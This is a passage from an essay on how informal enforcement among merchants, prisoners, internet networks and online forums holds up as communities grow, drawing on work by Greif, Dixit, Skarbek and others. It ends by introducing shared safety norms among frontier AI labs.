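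A record of who defaulted on whom could help separate these explanations. Cultural distance would look more important if dealers mostly cheated members of other communities, while credit would look more important if the defaulters were mostly firms with large bank loans, whatever their community. Such records are hard to get because the trade keeps its disputes secret. The available evidence better supports bank credit and the decline of De Beers, and growth may have made the damage harder to contain.

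### Judges and certificates

Dealers tried to restore confidence in arbitration by making it more formal. JCK reported a new policy in Israel that put a retired judge in charge of arbitrations worth $400,000 or more. The chairman of the Israel Diamond Institute hoped a neutral judge would renew people's confidence. A lawyer who had handled many arbitration cases told the magazine that the New York club had already done much to restore its own tribunal's credibility. The loss of confidence Richman described may therefore have been partly reversible.

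Disputes between members of different bourses could still end up in court. IDEX Online described a case in which a member of the New York club asked a court to confirm an arbitration award, while two members of the Israeli bourse asked it to cancel the award. Bernstein had found in 1992 that dealers rarely needed a court's confirmation, because a public hearing alone would badly damage the loser's reputation.

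Industry bodies also tried to give banks better information. India's export council and the Antwerp World Diamond Centre launched a shared system through which traders and banks could exchange compliance records. *Lend Us a Hand* describes the system in a magazine published by Rapaport's company. Rapaport is the dealer whom the New York club had once expelled over his price list. His company also rates the credit of jewellery manufacturers and other buyers, so it has become one of the information intermediaries the trade relies on.

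The dealers' institutions did much less about harm to people outside the trade, who could not complain to its arbitrators. Rebel groups in countries such as Angola and Sierra Leone sold diamonds to pay for their wars. Dealers bought the stones and mixed them with others in Antwerp, and Richman writes that the industry ignored where they came from for decades.

These purchases could still hurt every dealer, because customers might stop buying engagement rings if they associated them with killing. A norm against the purchases would therefore have partly resembled a restraint norm, although one purchase would not have ruined the market. Dealers shared an interest in such a norm but did not enforce one. Each buyer gained from cheap stones while the whole industry bore the risk, and once the stones were mixed, nobody could tell who had bought what.

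After a campaign led by Global Witness threatened demand for diamonds, the industry helped create the Kimberley Process in 2002, an international system for certifying where rough stones come from. Every international shipment needs a government-verified certificate, which customs officers in the importing country must check against the contents. De Beers also had a commercial reason to support the system, since keeping some stones off the market helped it control supply. In 2008, Richman was still unsure how well the certificates worked.

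## Did older merchant networks fail because they grew?

Too much changed in the diamond trade at once to isolate the effect of growth, but older merchant networks provide another test. Economists have often drawn a lesson about growth from the Maghribi traders of the eleventh century. *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (Edwards and Ogilvie 2008) quotes Douglass North, who wrote that the traders' methods worked in "relatively small homogeneous ethnic groups" but did not suit growing markets with diverse traders. North may be right about what such networks can do, but his claim doesn't establish how the Maghribi network ended.

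### The Maghribi traders

The Maghribis were Jewish traders from the Muslim West (North Africa west of Egypt, plus Muslim Sicily and Spain). Almost everything known about them comes from the Cairo Geniza, a room attached to a synagogue in Fustat (Old Cairo), where people left unwanted papers that might contain the name of God. One modern edition collects 818 of the traders' documents, mostly letters between merchants and their agents.

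A merchant in Fustat might need someone in Palermo to sell his goods. The agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. The economic historian Avner Greif argued in 1989 that the Maghribi traders prevented this by forming what he called a coalition. Members hired only each other as agents, and never hired one who had cheated a member. If an agent cheated a known cheat, the others did not hold it against him.

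In Greif's account, merchants join such a boycott because a known cheat costs more to employ. Suppose an agent could gain 30 by cheating and works for five merchants who each pay him 1 a period, which is enough to keep him honest in the worked example. If the other four merchants already shun him, the fifth would have to pay him about 3.33 a period to keep him honest, more than three times what an agent in good standing costs. The fifth merchant therefore shuns him too, but only as long as he expects the others to keep doing so.

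According to Greif, twelfth-century Genoese merchants relied more than the Maghribis did on courts and on an agent's fear of losing a single employer. He attributes the difference to culture, saying that Maghribis expected the whole group to respond to cheating and Genoese did not. *The Maghribi traders* (Greif 2012) reports that 71 percent of Maghribi traders worked as both merchants and agents, compared with 21 percent in Genoa. An agent who is also a merchant has money and goods in other traders' hands, which they can hold back if he cheats.

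The Maghribis also gossiped more. About 15 percent of what they wrote in their letters concerned other traders' behaviour. By contrast, a historian who studied thousands of letters in a Genoese archive found none that gave details of a deal to anyone outside it. (Those letters date from the sixteenth century, so they are weak evidence about Genoa in the twelfth.)

### Was there a coalition?

Edwards and Ogilvie argue that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. They point out that Maghribis could take a dispute to a Jewish court and then to the Muslim authorities, who sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Business friends often had formal partnerships too, which set out their investments, their profit shares and when they had to present accounts.

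Some of the dispute is over the meaning of single words. Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, complained that someone had condemned him over something heard in "the court". Edwards and Ogilvie took this to mean a court of law. Greif replies that the original word, *majlis*, could mean any place where people gathered, including a courtyard or a synagogue. Abūn also wrote that nobody in those lands would go into business with him. According to the historian Jessica Goldberg, he eventually cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his network.

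A case from about 1040 fits both sides' accounts better than either side admits. A merchant in Fustat accused Yaḥyā ben Mūsā, his agent in Tunisia, of keeping the proceeds of a sale. After several appeals to a court failed, the merchant threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what Yaḥyā had done. Yaḥyā complained that people had turned against him and that his debtors were refusing to pay. Edwards and Ogilvie note that this happened after a power of attorney arrived, and they think it concerned a separate matter, his father's estate. Greif thinks it was the same dispute. Even if Greif is right, a legal document seems to have helped spread the accusation, and people with no part in the deal punished Yaḥyā.

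Greif also counted lawsuits between Maghribis over an agent's conduct. He found at most four in the works Edwards and Ogilvie cite, and no case that a Muslim court heard. At most six of the 745 documents in one collection are court papers that might concern such disputes. About 5 percent of merchants' letters mention a legal dispute of any kind.

Courts may have been important even if the records show few lawsuits, because an effective court might deter so much cheating that few people need to sue. Edwards and Ogilvie also argue that records in Arabic script, which Muslim courts used, were less likely to end up in the Geniza. Greif answers that most civil cases between Jews went to Jewish courts, and that many Arabic papers survived anyway.

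His comparison with inheritance cases is more persuasive. When an agent died abroad, the law required a court to settle the estate, and 13 such cases survive, compared with at most six disputes over agents' conduct. Each merchant could leave only one estate but dealt with many agents, so if merchants had routinely sued their agents, those suits should greatly outnumber the estate cases. The courts could also be slow to help. In 1085 a merchant in Alexandria was only beginning to sue a partner who had avoided him for about ten years.

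The evidence that the Maghribis kept to themselves is less exact. In Greif's sample, about 2 percent of their agents were Muslim. In Genoa, outsiders sent or carried at least 18.3 percent of the value that went abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164. Around 1190, a third of the people in Genoa's long-distance trade were foreigners or came from nearby towns. The first figure is a share of agents, the second a share of value and the third a share of everyone in the trade. The first also leaves out any non-Muslim outsiders the Maghribis hired. The Maghribis were probably more closed than the Genoese, but these figures are too different to show by how much.

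Both sides have moved since the argument began. In 2008 Edwards and Ogilvie called the legal system the main way the Maghribis enforced contracts. By 2012, according to Greif's *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, a web page by one of the parties, Edwards and Ogilvie held that the evidence was too poor to tell how much courts mattered. In the published version of *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, they accept that some traders formed a network of trusted associates, which helped with informal enforcement.

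Greif now denies that he ever described an exclusive group practising collective ostracism, although his 1989 definition comes close to that. He also leaves open exactly who belonged. Goldberg (2012) describes the same merchants using both gossip and legal mechanisms. The evidence therefore supports multilateral punishment among the Maghribis, but not a closed coalition that had agreed rules and did without courts.

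### Why did the Maghribi network end?

Nothing in this debate suggests that the Maghribi network broke down because it had too many members. On Greif's theory, it had a reason to stay small. An outsider who expects no further work from other members has less to lose by cheating, so he costs more to employ. The Maghribis thought trade with Christian Europe was the most profitable, yet they did not use Italian Jewish traders as agents.

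The Maghribi group changed somewhat as members in Egypt married into families of local Jewish traders, then moved more of their business to the Syrian coast, where those families had traded before. The traders who joined through these marriages brought useful contacts and had relatives in the network who could hear about their conduct.

In the eleventh century, the powers on the Mediterranean's southern coast weakened and the northern coast took over the leading role in trade, according to medieval.eu's *Calamity and Transition*, a summary of research by Romney David Smith. That would have hurt merchants based in the south however well they enforced their agreements. This is only circumstantial evidence about what ended the Maghribi network, but it is stronger than the evidence that growth did. Keeping outsiders at a distance may have protected the traders' trust in one another while leaving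 them dependent on a declining region.

### Credit in Mexican California

The merchants of Mexican California are a better test, because their network did grow. In the 1830s California was a remote, thinly populated province with little coin and no banks. Merchants could seldom rely on courts either. Mexican law provided for them, but *California Without Law* (2023) reports that, to a considerable extent, nobody set them up.

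Trade prospered anyway. Merchants formed partnerships to buy goods abroad, and they handled other merchants' goods, which they could have kept or sold for themselves. Clay (1997) argues in *Trade without Law*, based on their business letters, that they prevented such cheating with a coalition that made a merchant's future business depend on past conduct. A merchant who cheated one colleague could expect punishment from others.

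This coalition expanded during the 1830s and kept working, then collapsed around 1848 and 1849, at about the time of the Gold Rush. American forces had occupied California in 1846, so the conquest did not destroy the coalition at once. *Discounting gold* recounts that the Gold Rush drew first tens and then hundreds of thousands of people, most of them young men from the Atlantic states. Prices soared, and trade in San Francisco boomed.

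The timing points to the Gold Rush more than to conquest as the cause of the network's failure, but the Gold Rush could have weakened the merchants' threat of shunning in several ways at once. Established merchants could not know most of the newcomers. A merchant shunned by the old network could sell to people who had never heard of him. Anyone who planned to make a fortune and go home had little future business to lose.

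Rising prices may also have made cheating more tempting. In the worked example, suppose the consignment doubles in value to 60 while the trader's regular business grows only from 5 to 6 a period. A boycott would then cost the trader 54, less than the goods are worth, so the trader keeps them even if every partner hears about it and joins in.

Reputation still worked for some people during the rush. Miners who had left their families behind needed support if they fell ill. In *Insurance Without Kin*, Clay finds that they formed coalitions to share this risk, and that reputation kept members to their promises. New informal orders could therefore form among strangers within a few years of the old one's collapse.

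Rules about mining claims were less successful. Miners wrote codes for their own districts, and Clay and Wright (2004) found in *Order Without Law* that these codes gave as much attention to the rights of people who took over others' claims as to those of the holders. They found that the result was constant insecurity and litigation, contrary to the many scholars who have credited the codes with making claims secure without a government. Miners were racing for a small number of rich deposits. A miner could probably gain more from a single good claim than his reputation was worth, but not from refusing to support a sick companion for a few weeks.

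### Towns that answered for their merchants' debts

Medieval towns in much of Europe used group responsibility, as prison gangs did much later, to make trade between strangers safer. Greif's *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis* explains how this worked. If a merchant from Lucca borrowed money in London and did not repay it, for example, the lender complained to London's court, which demanded the money from Lucca. If Lucca refused, London seized the goods of any Lucca merchant in the city. Lucca could avoid paying only by giving up its trade with London, so it had good reason to pay and then collect from the defaulter.

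Greif argues that the system worked because each court favoured its own citizens. Lucca's court punished the defaulter to protect its other merchants, as in Fearon and Laitin's account of groups that police their own members. A foreign lender could therefore expect fair treatment from the court without knowing anything about the borrower's past.

In Greif's model, the defaulter has to repay the debt with interest, plus the lender's cost of complaining and both courts' costs of checking the complaint. If these come to 30, 1, 2 and 2, the defaulter pays 35 and would have done better to repay the 30. This is true even on his last voyage before he retires, when a boycott would hardly hurt him. Two conditions have to hold:

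- The borrower's town must value its future trade, and any goods that the other town has seized, at more than the 35 that the dispute costs.
- The lender's town must gain more from continued trade than it could by keeping every foreign merchant's goods.

Courts in two towns sometimes disagreed in good faith about whether a merchant had paid, and trade between the towns then stopped for a while. Greif explains that these stoppages had to be costly, because otherwise one town could invent debts and the other could deny real ones.

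The system was widespread. Of 44 surviving Florentine treaties from before 1300, 33 regulated it. By 1256, towns with 65 percent of England's urban population had charters that allowed such seizures. In 1155, even university students in Bologna asked for protection from losing their belongings over the debts of people from their home towns.

### Did growing towns undermine it?

Greif (2002) argues that group responsibility contributed to its own decline, which he dates to the late thirteenth century. It encouraged trade, which helped towns grow, and the system was harder to operate in larger towns.

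One reason is that a town can answer only for people it recognises as members. As towns grew and multiplied, townspeople knew fewer of their neighbours, and outsiders learned enough about other towns to pretend to come from them. In 1275 a court at the English fair of St Ives held some Leicester merchants liable for the debt of Thomas Coventry of Leicester. They replied that he had never belonged to their community. Coventry then turned up, said he was from Leicester and sued the original plaintiffs for making false accusations. Those he sued claimed the court had no authority over them because they were from London, which was exempt from the system.

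If a defaulter gains 30 and pays 35 when his town catches him, he expects to profit unless the chance of catching him is at least 30/35, or 86 percent. Harsher penalties could make up for some of the confusion. Some English boroughs charged defaulters twice what they had cost the town, and at a penalty of 60 a 50 percent chance would be enough. Debtors could also run away before anyone punished them. Between 1254 and 1298, Florence made at least twelve treaties with other cities that let each detain the other's fleeing merchants.

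Growing towns also became more unequal, which divided their members over whether to keep group responsibility for debts. Rich merchants could already borrow on their own reputations and had property abroad as security. Group responsibility did little for them, and it put that property at risk whenever a poorer neighbour failed to pay. After such merchants gained control of Florence, they negotiated treaties to move away from group responsibility. In 1279 Florence, Venice, Genoa and most of the cities in several Italian regions agreed to abolish it for commercial debts. In England, some merchants obtained royal licences that protected them from seizure for other people's debts.

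Differences in wealth mattered most here. The rich merchants understood what the system required of them but no longer gained from it. This problem was different from cultural distance, so translating the rules or teaching newcomers local customs would not have solved it.

### Evidence against a simple decline

The evidence that growth gradually weakened group responsibility is thin. Greif notes that English merchants could pay to register a debt with the royal chancery and rely on the common law instead. They registered one debt in 1257, four in 1269 and 43 in 1271. He takes this as a sign that group responsibility was failing, but a jump from four to 43 in two years looks more like the result of a sudden change than of slowly growing towns. Florence authorised at least 36 seizures between 1302 and 1314, but there are no comparable figures from before 1302 to show whether disputes had become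 more common.

Group responsibility also lasted long after its supposed decline, evidently because towns still found it useful when they had nothing better. The French king put royal officers in charge of justice at the Champagne fairs, where merchants from northern and southern Europe met, but in 1326 he concluded that this had reduced trade and restored the old system. Group responsibility appears in 42 percent of the London mayor's letters about economic matters from 1324 to 1333, and in 35 percent of those from 1360 to 1370. German towns were still using it widely in the fifteenth century.

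Scholars also disagree about how much the fairs depended on group responsibility. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) proposed that the fairs' judges kept records of cheats, which merchants could consult before a deal. Greif objects that nobody could reliably check a stranger's identity, and that a merchant with a bad record could send an agent in his place. But the rule Greif cites, which excluded a defaulter's fellow townspeople from the fairs if their town did not make him pay, dates from 1260. The fairs had been important for about a century by then, so something else may have supported much of their early trade.

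State courts may also explain the decline. Masten and Prüfer's *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions* (2013) presents a model in which courts weaken a community's own enforcement. They find it consistent with state courts replacing medieval merchant law as the costs and risks of long-distance trade changed. But better courts cannot be the whole explanation, because in England the Crown abolished group responsibility for debt in 1275, before it had a good replacement. The Crown admitted in a statute of 1283 that lenders had become poorer because they had no quick legal way to recover their money.

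The outcome depended on whether a ruler could provide an alternative. English kings gradually built a system in which each debtor answered for his own debts. Germany had no ruler strong enough to do that, and merchants there sometimes hired a lord with a private army to make a town pay. Frankfurt was involved in at least 229 such feuds between 1380 and 1433.

### Growth, diversity, exit or force?

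| | Maghribi traders | Merchants in California | Medieval towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | No sign that it did harm | Manageable in the 1830s, but not during the Gold Rush | Made membership easier to fake |
| Diversity | Probably few outsiders worked as agents | Many strangers arrived, but their separate effect is unknown | Rich members turned against the system |
| Exit | No clear evidence | Newcomers probably gave cheats other customers | Debtors fled and some merchants got exemptions |
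| Force from outside | Southern powers weakened, a likely cause | Conquest came shortly before the collapse | The English Crown abolished the system for debts |

The evidence that growth caused these networks to fail is strongest for the medieval towns, where there is direct evidence of people disputing who belonged to which community. But even there the system survived for generations in some places, and politics often decided when it ended. The Maghribis are a poor test of this explanation because they seem to have avoided much of the growth.

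The Californian case suggests that the speed of growth may matter as much as a community's size. Dixit's result that honesty reaches less far in larger worlds comes from comparing settled communities, so it does not cover the effect of speed. In the 1830s, the Californian merchants had years to learn how each new colleague behaved, but they had only months to judge the traders who came for gold. We cannot tell from this case how much of the collapse was due to that speed, because the newcomers arrived at the same time as higher prices, new customers and a new government.

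## Which informal orders survived growth, and what did they change?

The merchants of Mexican California lost their informal order soon after the Gold Rush began. Prisoners in the same state lost theirs a century later as their numbers grew, but they built another in its place.

Prisons help to separate growth from the other explanations, because prisoners cannot leave. Order is also hard to keep there, because prisoners cannot choose their company and offenders are on average less patient than other people, so the threat of future losses deters them less.

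### From the convict code to gangs

In *The Puzzle of Global Prison Order*, the political scientist David Skarbek (2016) compares the convict code, the unwritten rules that Californian prisoners followed until the 1960s, with what came later. The code forbade lying, stealing and defaulting on debts. No one was in charge of it, and each prisoner decided for himself whether to gossip about an offender, shun him, refuse to back him up or attack him.

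California held a few thousand prisoners in the 1940s and more than 170,000 in 2006, when its average prison held 5,200. It had four prisons in 1945 and 35 in 2015. Prisoners often served one sentence across several prisons, and their reputations did not easily follow them.

Dixit's formula for shared acquaintances gives a rough idea of how prison size affects gossip. If each prisoner knows 60 others, two prisoners in a prison of 710, the English average, are almost certain to have an acquaintance in common, but in a prison of 5,200 the chance is only 50 percent.

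Violence rose during the 1950s and 1960s, and prisoners formed gangs to protect themselves. The gangs then began to enforce a system of group responsibility. Every man must now affiliate with a group, usually of his own race, though few become full gang members. If he can't pay a debt, his group may pay it for him or make him work it off, perhaps by attacking someone. Often his own group beats him badly enough to satisfy the creditor's group. A lender needs to know only the borrower's group, as in the medieval towns.

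Gang leaders also question new arrivals, keep lists of troublemakers and ask members in other prisons who is in good standing. They do this because disorder costs them money. When a fight breaks out, guards confine everyone from the racial groups involved to their cells, which stops the drug trade.

Medieval towns had trouble with group responsibility once strangers could pretend to come from somewhere else. Californian prison gangs avoid this problem by making membership permanent and exclusive, and by sorting people by race, which strangers can see. Skarbek thinks this helps explain why the state's prisons are more segregated today than they were in the 1940s and 1950s.

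### Was it size or diversity?

California's prison population became larger and more diverse. White prisoners outnumbered minority prisoners two to one in 1951 but were outnumbered three to one by 2011. The chance that two men picked at random came from different ethnic groups rose from about 56 to 69 percent.

The women's prisons were just as diverse in 2011, at 70 percent, but had no gangs. California held about 5,400 women in 2015, roughly as many as the average men's prison held in 2006. Some women form small "families", in which one may act as the mother and another as the father. The families overlap, their members can leave, and they don't divide by race. In England and Wales, according to figures that Skarbek cites, female prisoners assaulted each other twice as often as male prisoners did, so lower violence among women does not seem to explain the lack of gangs.

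English men's prisons also lack such gangs. The largest of these prisons held about 1,700 people in 2015, fewer than the smallest men's prison in California. The sociologist Coretta Phillips spent 1,079 hours in two English prisons, and the prisoners she interviewed denied that organised gangs existed there. But England is a less clean comparison than the women's prisons, because its prisoners are less diverse than California's and tend to know each other already. In the interview *Why We Have Prison Gangs*, Skarbek explains that England holds people close to home, so even a first-time prisoner meets others from his neighbourhood.

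Diversity therefore seems to matter less than size in prisons, though it may make a large prison harder to govern. Size alone does not produce gangs. Some Soviet labour camps were huge, but officials repressed prisoners too harshly for gangs to take hold. Gangs became powerful in Brazil, where researchers found one prison with five officers for 4,200 prisoners, even though Brazil's prisoners were only slightly more diverse than England's.

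At the other extreme, the average prison in Norway, Sweden or Denmark holds fewer than 100 people and has about one staff member per prisoner. Prisoners in one Norwegian prison shared drugs they had smuggled out of their treatment sessions and expected others to share in return. They lived in units of 20 to 30, came from the same nearby city and could easily see who failed to share. One prisoner said it was impossible to get into debt there.

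These comparisons involve few prison systems, which differ in many ways, and Skarbek says he cannot draw causal inferences on the subject. Butler, Slade and Dias, in *Self-Governing Prisons*, found qualified support for his theory in Kyrgyzstan, Northern Ireland and Brazil. They add that the theory does little to explain why one gang dominates in some places and several compete in others.

### What order costs the prisoners

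The convict code could be brutal, but it held a man responsible mainly for his own actions. Under the gangs, he may have to join a riot over someone else's quarrel. Gangs also refuse to take responsibility for sex offenders, informants and former police officers, whom other prisoners assault. A man condemned by a gang gets no hearing, and Skarbek says he may not learn of the decision until someone tries to carry it out.

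It is also unclear how much safety prisoners get in return. Killings and riots in American prisons have declined since the 1970s, when gangs took hold, but prison management improved over the same period. Skarbek claims only that a prison of the same size and diversity would be more violent without any gangs. Small Arms Survey (2010), a research organisation's yearbook, found no simple relationship between the strength of prison gangs and the level of armed violence. It warned that conflict between strong gangs tends to be extreme when it breaks out.

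Prisoners at San Pedro in Bolivia have built a milder order. The prison was designed for 400 people and holds about 1,500. Guards prevent escapes and do almost nothing else. The prisoners live in eight housing sections, each with elected representatives and committees that settle disputes. Prisoners buy or rent their cells. A buyer gets a written title, which the section's representative stamps, and pays the section a fee of 20 to 25 percent of the price.

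Cell owners in San Pedro prison have a reason to keep their section in order because a cell in a well-run section sells for more. Candidates for office must have lived in the prison for at least six months, own a cell outright and have no debts, so the people in charge have something to lose. The prison is still dangerous for some, and prisoners who fail to pay drug debts are often assaulted and sometimes killed.

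### Networks that connect on a handshake

The internet grew far larger than any prison system, yet the companies that run its networks still rely mostly on unwritten agreements. To connect its customers to the rest of the internet, a network can pay another network to carry their traffic, which is called transit. Two networks can also agree to exchange traffic bound for each other's customers, usually for free, which is called peering.

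Woodcock and Adhikari (2011), in *Survey of Characteristics of Internet Carrier Interconnection Agreements*, collected details of 142,210 peering agreements for Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that supports internet infrastructure. The agreements covered 4,331 networks in 96 countries, about 86 percent of the world's carriers. Only 698 (0.49 percent) were in writing. The rest were "handshake" agreements on terms that both sides already understood. Under those terms, each network passes on only the routes to its own customers, uses the same standard protocol and takes reasonable care to prevent abuse.

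The number of carriers then grew by half, from 5,039 to 7,557 in the *2016 Survey of Internet Carrier Interconnection Agreements* (Woodcock and Frigino, 2016). The share of agreements without a written contract did not fall, and was 99.93 percent in the later survey.

One reason is that the injured network can punish a breach by itself. Suppose peering saves each network 1 a period compared with paying for transit. Disconnection then costs the offender 9, the same as losing one partner in the worked example. This deters any abuse that would gain the offender less than 9 before the other side noticed, however many other networks there are. The injured network can still send its traffic by transit after disconnecting, so it has little reason to tolerate abuse.

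The terms also leave little to argue about. In 99.73 percent of the agreements, both sides had the same terms, and most agreements involved no payment that either side could withhold. A newcomer can often join a standing agreement among many networks instead of negotiating with each one. At the Hong Kong exchange, all 144 members peered with each other, making 10,296 pairs.

Large carriers with more at stake are warier of informal agreements. Hannigan and Snijders (2017), in *Interconnection agreements at scale*, call it a myth that all interconnection is "a wink and a handshake". They accept that informality may work for setting up and ending connections at an exchange, but not for protecting critical business interests. The surveys are compatible with this view because they count every agreement equally, whether the connection is between two small firms or carries a large part of a country's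 traffic.

These networks are still within reach of the courts, even without a written contract. The first survey recorded which country's law governed each agreement. American and Canadian networks nearly always used US or Canadian law in agreements with foreign networks. Russian, Ukrainian and Romanian networks always used the other side's law in agreements with networks outside those three countries. Peering is therefore good evidence that handshake agreements can work among thousands of firms, but weaker evidence that they would work without a state behind them.

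In the mid-1990s, some large carriers tried to keep the order small. They called themselves "tier-1" networks and tried to peer only with each other. According to Woodcock and Adhikari, the excluded networks peered among themselves and grew much faster, until the closed group no longer mattered much.

### Forums that took in a flood of newcomers

Each September, new university students joined the online discussion network Usenet and broke its customs until regular users taught them how to behave. In 1993 commercial providers began to connect their customers, newcomers arrived all year, and regulars complained of an "Eternal September".

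In *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016) studied NoSleep, a Reddit forum for horror stories that avoided this erosion. Readers there must comment as if every story were true, so a newcomer who writes "nice story, but ghosts aren't real" spoils it for everyone. In 2014 Reddit began subscribing new users to NoSleep automatically, and its membership grew into the millions. Members said in interviews that the forum had grown without serious trouble.

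Kiene and his co-authors attribute the forum's survival to an active, well-organised team of moderators, ordinary members who cared enough to correct or report others, and software that limited the damage from breaches. Moderators could delete a disbelieving comment before many people saw it, which undid most of the harm. This makes the norm much easier to protect than a norm against theft. The interviews may make the forum look healthier than it was, because people who disliked the change had less reason to stay.

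A larger study had similar results. In *Better When It Was Smaller?*, Lin, Salehi and colleagues (2017) analysed 45 million comments from ten forums that Reddit had promoted in this way. Users' ratings of comments dipped just after the promotion and then recovered, in some cases to higher levels than before. Complaints about poor content did not become more common, and the forums' language did not become more like the rest of Reddit's. Ratings held up better where moderation was strong. Members did, however, concentrate their attention on a smaller share of the posts.

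A community can also defend its norms so well that it drives newcomers away. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2013) examined why the number of active editors on the English Wikipedia had been falling since 2007. As the site became popular, volunteers built software to find and undo vandalism quickly. The software also made it easy to reject the clumsy first edits of people who meant well. Newcomers were about as likely as before to act in good faith, but editors rejected more of their work, and newcomers whose work was rejected were less likely to stay. The site's written rules had also become harder for newer editors to change.

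Wikipedia's defences preserved the quality of its articles but left it with fewer future editors. They resemble the probation that traders impose on strangers, except that nobody had decided how difficult Wikipedia should make things for honest newcomers.

### Local monitors who share the news

Each Reddit forum has its own moderators, who know its customs. Dixit showed in *Two-Tier Market Institutions* why local monitors like these can keep order in a world too large for a single monitor.

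As in Dixit's model of gossip, traders stand around a circle, here of circumference C, with D trades per unit of length. Checking a trade costs a monitor φ times the distance to it, because people with unfamiliar customs or language are harder to judge. One monitor for the whole circle would have to check trades up to C/2 away on either side, at a total cost of φDC²/4.

Now divide the circle into M markets of equal length and put a monitor in the middle of each. When monitors catch a cheat, they send the name to a central office, which passes it on to the other markets. They also report when there is nothing to report, since silence might only mean that a message had gone astray. Reporting costs ψC for each market, because messages have farther to travel in a larger circle. The total cost is then

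φDC²/(4M) + ψMC.

Adding markets lowers the cost of checking but raises the cost of reporting. Total cost is lowest, at √(φψD) × C^1.5, when the number of markets is ½√(φDC/ψ). Local monitors cost less than a single monitor whenever φDC is greater than 16ψ. The table sets φ, ψ and D to 1.

| Circumference | Best number of markets | Cost per trade with one monitor | Cost per trade with local monitors |
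|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 64 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 256 | 8 | 64 | 16 |

Costs still rise as the circle gets larger, but more slowly. A community can also grow without enlarging its circle, because the circumference measures how different its members are, while the density measures how much trade takes place among similar people. With local monitors, doubling trade on the same circle lowers the cost per trade by about 29 percent, because the same few messages protect more deals. Doubling the circle raises the cost per trade by about 41 percent. In this model, growth makes order more expensive only when newcomers are culturally distant, and newcomers who resemble existing members lower its cost for everyone.

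The diamond trade's bourses work roughly like this, and Dixit had them in mind. But the model assumes that monitors never make mistakes, that everybody knows what counts as cheating and that traders everywhere will shun a cheat once they hear the name. Local monitors may also favour local people in a dispute with a foreigner. Dixit suggests letting a foreign observer attend the hearing, and perhaps allowing appeals. Either would bring back some of the difficulty of judging people at a distance.

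### Does a reputation system weaken trust?

Online marketplaces replaced gossip with public ratings. On eBay, buyers and sellers rate each other after a sale, and anyone can see the totals. As the site grew, ratings were not enough, and Dixit notes that eBay turned to more formal controls. Its chief executive, Meg Whitman, said in 2001 that the company had expected fraud once its community was more like New York City than a small town.

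Formal controls can undermine trust. People who are honest only because a contract forces them to be may never learn to trust each other, and once the contract is gone, they may behave worse than if they had never had one. Kuwabara (2015), in *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?*, tested whether ratings have the same effect.

In the first experiment, 101 students played clients who hired a series of agents online. Clients had 10 points to spend in each round, and each point spent returned 3 points for good work or half a point for bad work. Some students had no protection. Others had a contract that would probably fine a dishonest agent, dealt with the same agent each time, or could see and give ratings. The agents were really a computer program that always did good work. After eight rounds, Kuwabara moved everyone to a market with new agents and no protection.

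Clients with contracts had spent the most while the contracts lasted, but in the new market they spent less than people who had never had protection. Those who had dealt with one agent spent about the same as the unprotected group, so dealing with a familiar partner had not taught them to trust strangers. Those who had used ratings spent about 1.6 points more per round than that group, apparently because dealing with rated strangers had taught them to trust strangers.

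In a second experiment, 83 students played the agent. When the protections ended, those who had worked under ratings did more good work than those who had worked under contracts or for a single client. But they were not clearly more honest than unprotected agents had been at the start, so Kuwabara concludes only that ratings may keep honesty from falling as far.

Kuwabara ran the experiments again with contracts weak enough that people trusted them no more than ratings, in case the students with contracts had reacted badly because they had lost the strongest protection. The ratings group still behaved better afterwards. Kuwabara's explanation is that ratings leave some risk, so people who take it come to see themselves as trusting, while people with a contract can credit the contract instead. In a further study, eBay users who had just recalled their own feedback scores were more trusting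 and trustworthy in a game with a stranger.

These effects lasted for at least a few rounds among people who had met few or no cheats. A market full of false reviews might have the opposite effect. Still, the results are a reason for communities to try ratings before contracts where both would work, since a failed rating system may leave more goodwill behind.

### What replaces a failed norm?

Communities that outgrow gossip have several replacements to choose from, and many combine them.

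| Replacement | Examples | What it needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller units | Diamond bourses, San Pedro's housing sections | Monitors who know their members and share news | Monitors favour their own people |
| Group responsibility | Californian gangs, medieval towns | Membership that outsiders can recognise | Innocent members suffer, and people without a group have no protection |
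| Record keepers | eBay's ratings, the gangs' lists | Accurate records that people cannot escape by changing their names | False reports, or records that nobody checks |
| Private organisations | Reddit's moderators, prison committees | Someone with both the power and a reason to keep order | Members have little protection from those in charge |
| The state | The English Crown's system for debts | Officials, money and force | High costs, and weaker informal enforcement |

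Peering networks didn't need to replace their handshake agreements with any of these, because each network could protect itself by disconnecting. Communities can rely on this only if a single breach does little harm and the victim notices it quickly.

Sometimes a sovereign takes over, as Hobbes would have expected. In the prisons of São Paulo, a gang called the First Command of the Capital consolidated its power in 2006, disarmed everyone else by banning knives, and held its own courts. Killings fell substantially. The English Crown likewise replaced the towns' responsibility for debts with a system of its own.

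More often in these cases, power stayed divided. California's prisons have several rival gangs, San Pedro prison has eight sections, and thousands of internet networks peer with no one in charge. Many of these orders still depend on a stronger authority. Californian gang leaders keep the peace partly because violence would lead guards to lock down their customers. *Prison Gangs and the Community Responsibility System* presents a model in which the warden limits the gangs' influence by keeping several of them in competition. Reddit's moderators can delete comments only because the company that owns the site lets them.

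A single sovereign therefore did not usually take over in these communities, though few of them kept order entirely by themselves. They are not a random sample, since scholars are more likely to study an order that survived in an interesting form than one that vanished. Still, these cases show that a community has more choices after gossip fails than Hobbes allowed, and that a stronger power can support an informal order without replacing it.

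## What have new labs done to the norms among AI developers?

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company or institute that builds AI models near the highest capability of the time. Labs compete hard for customers and staff, but since 2023 they have also come to share some norms about dangerous models. Three of these norms have left a public record:

- A lab publishes a safety framework, a document stating which risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.
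- Before releasing a model, the lab tests whether it could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-protected computers.
- The lab reports the results, usually in a "system card" or "model card" that comes out with the model.

All three support a restraint norm, that a lab should hold back a model it cannot make safe enough. A lab can publish a framework and report its tests without losing sales, but holding back a finished model costs it revenue and may let a rival overtake it.

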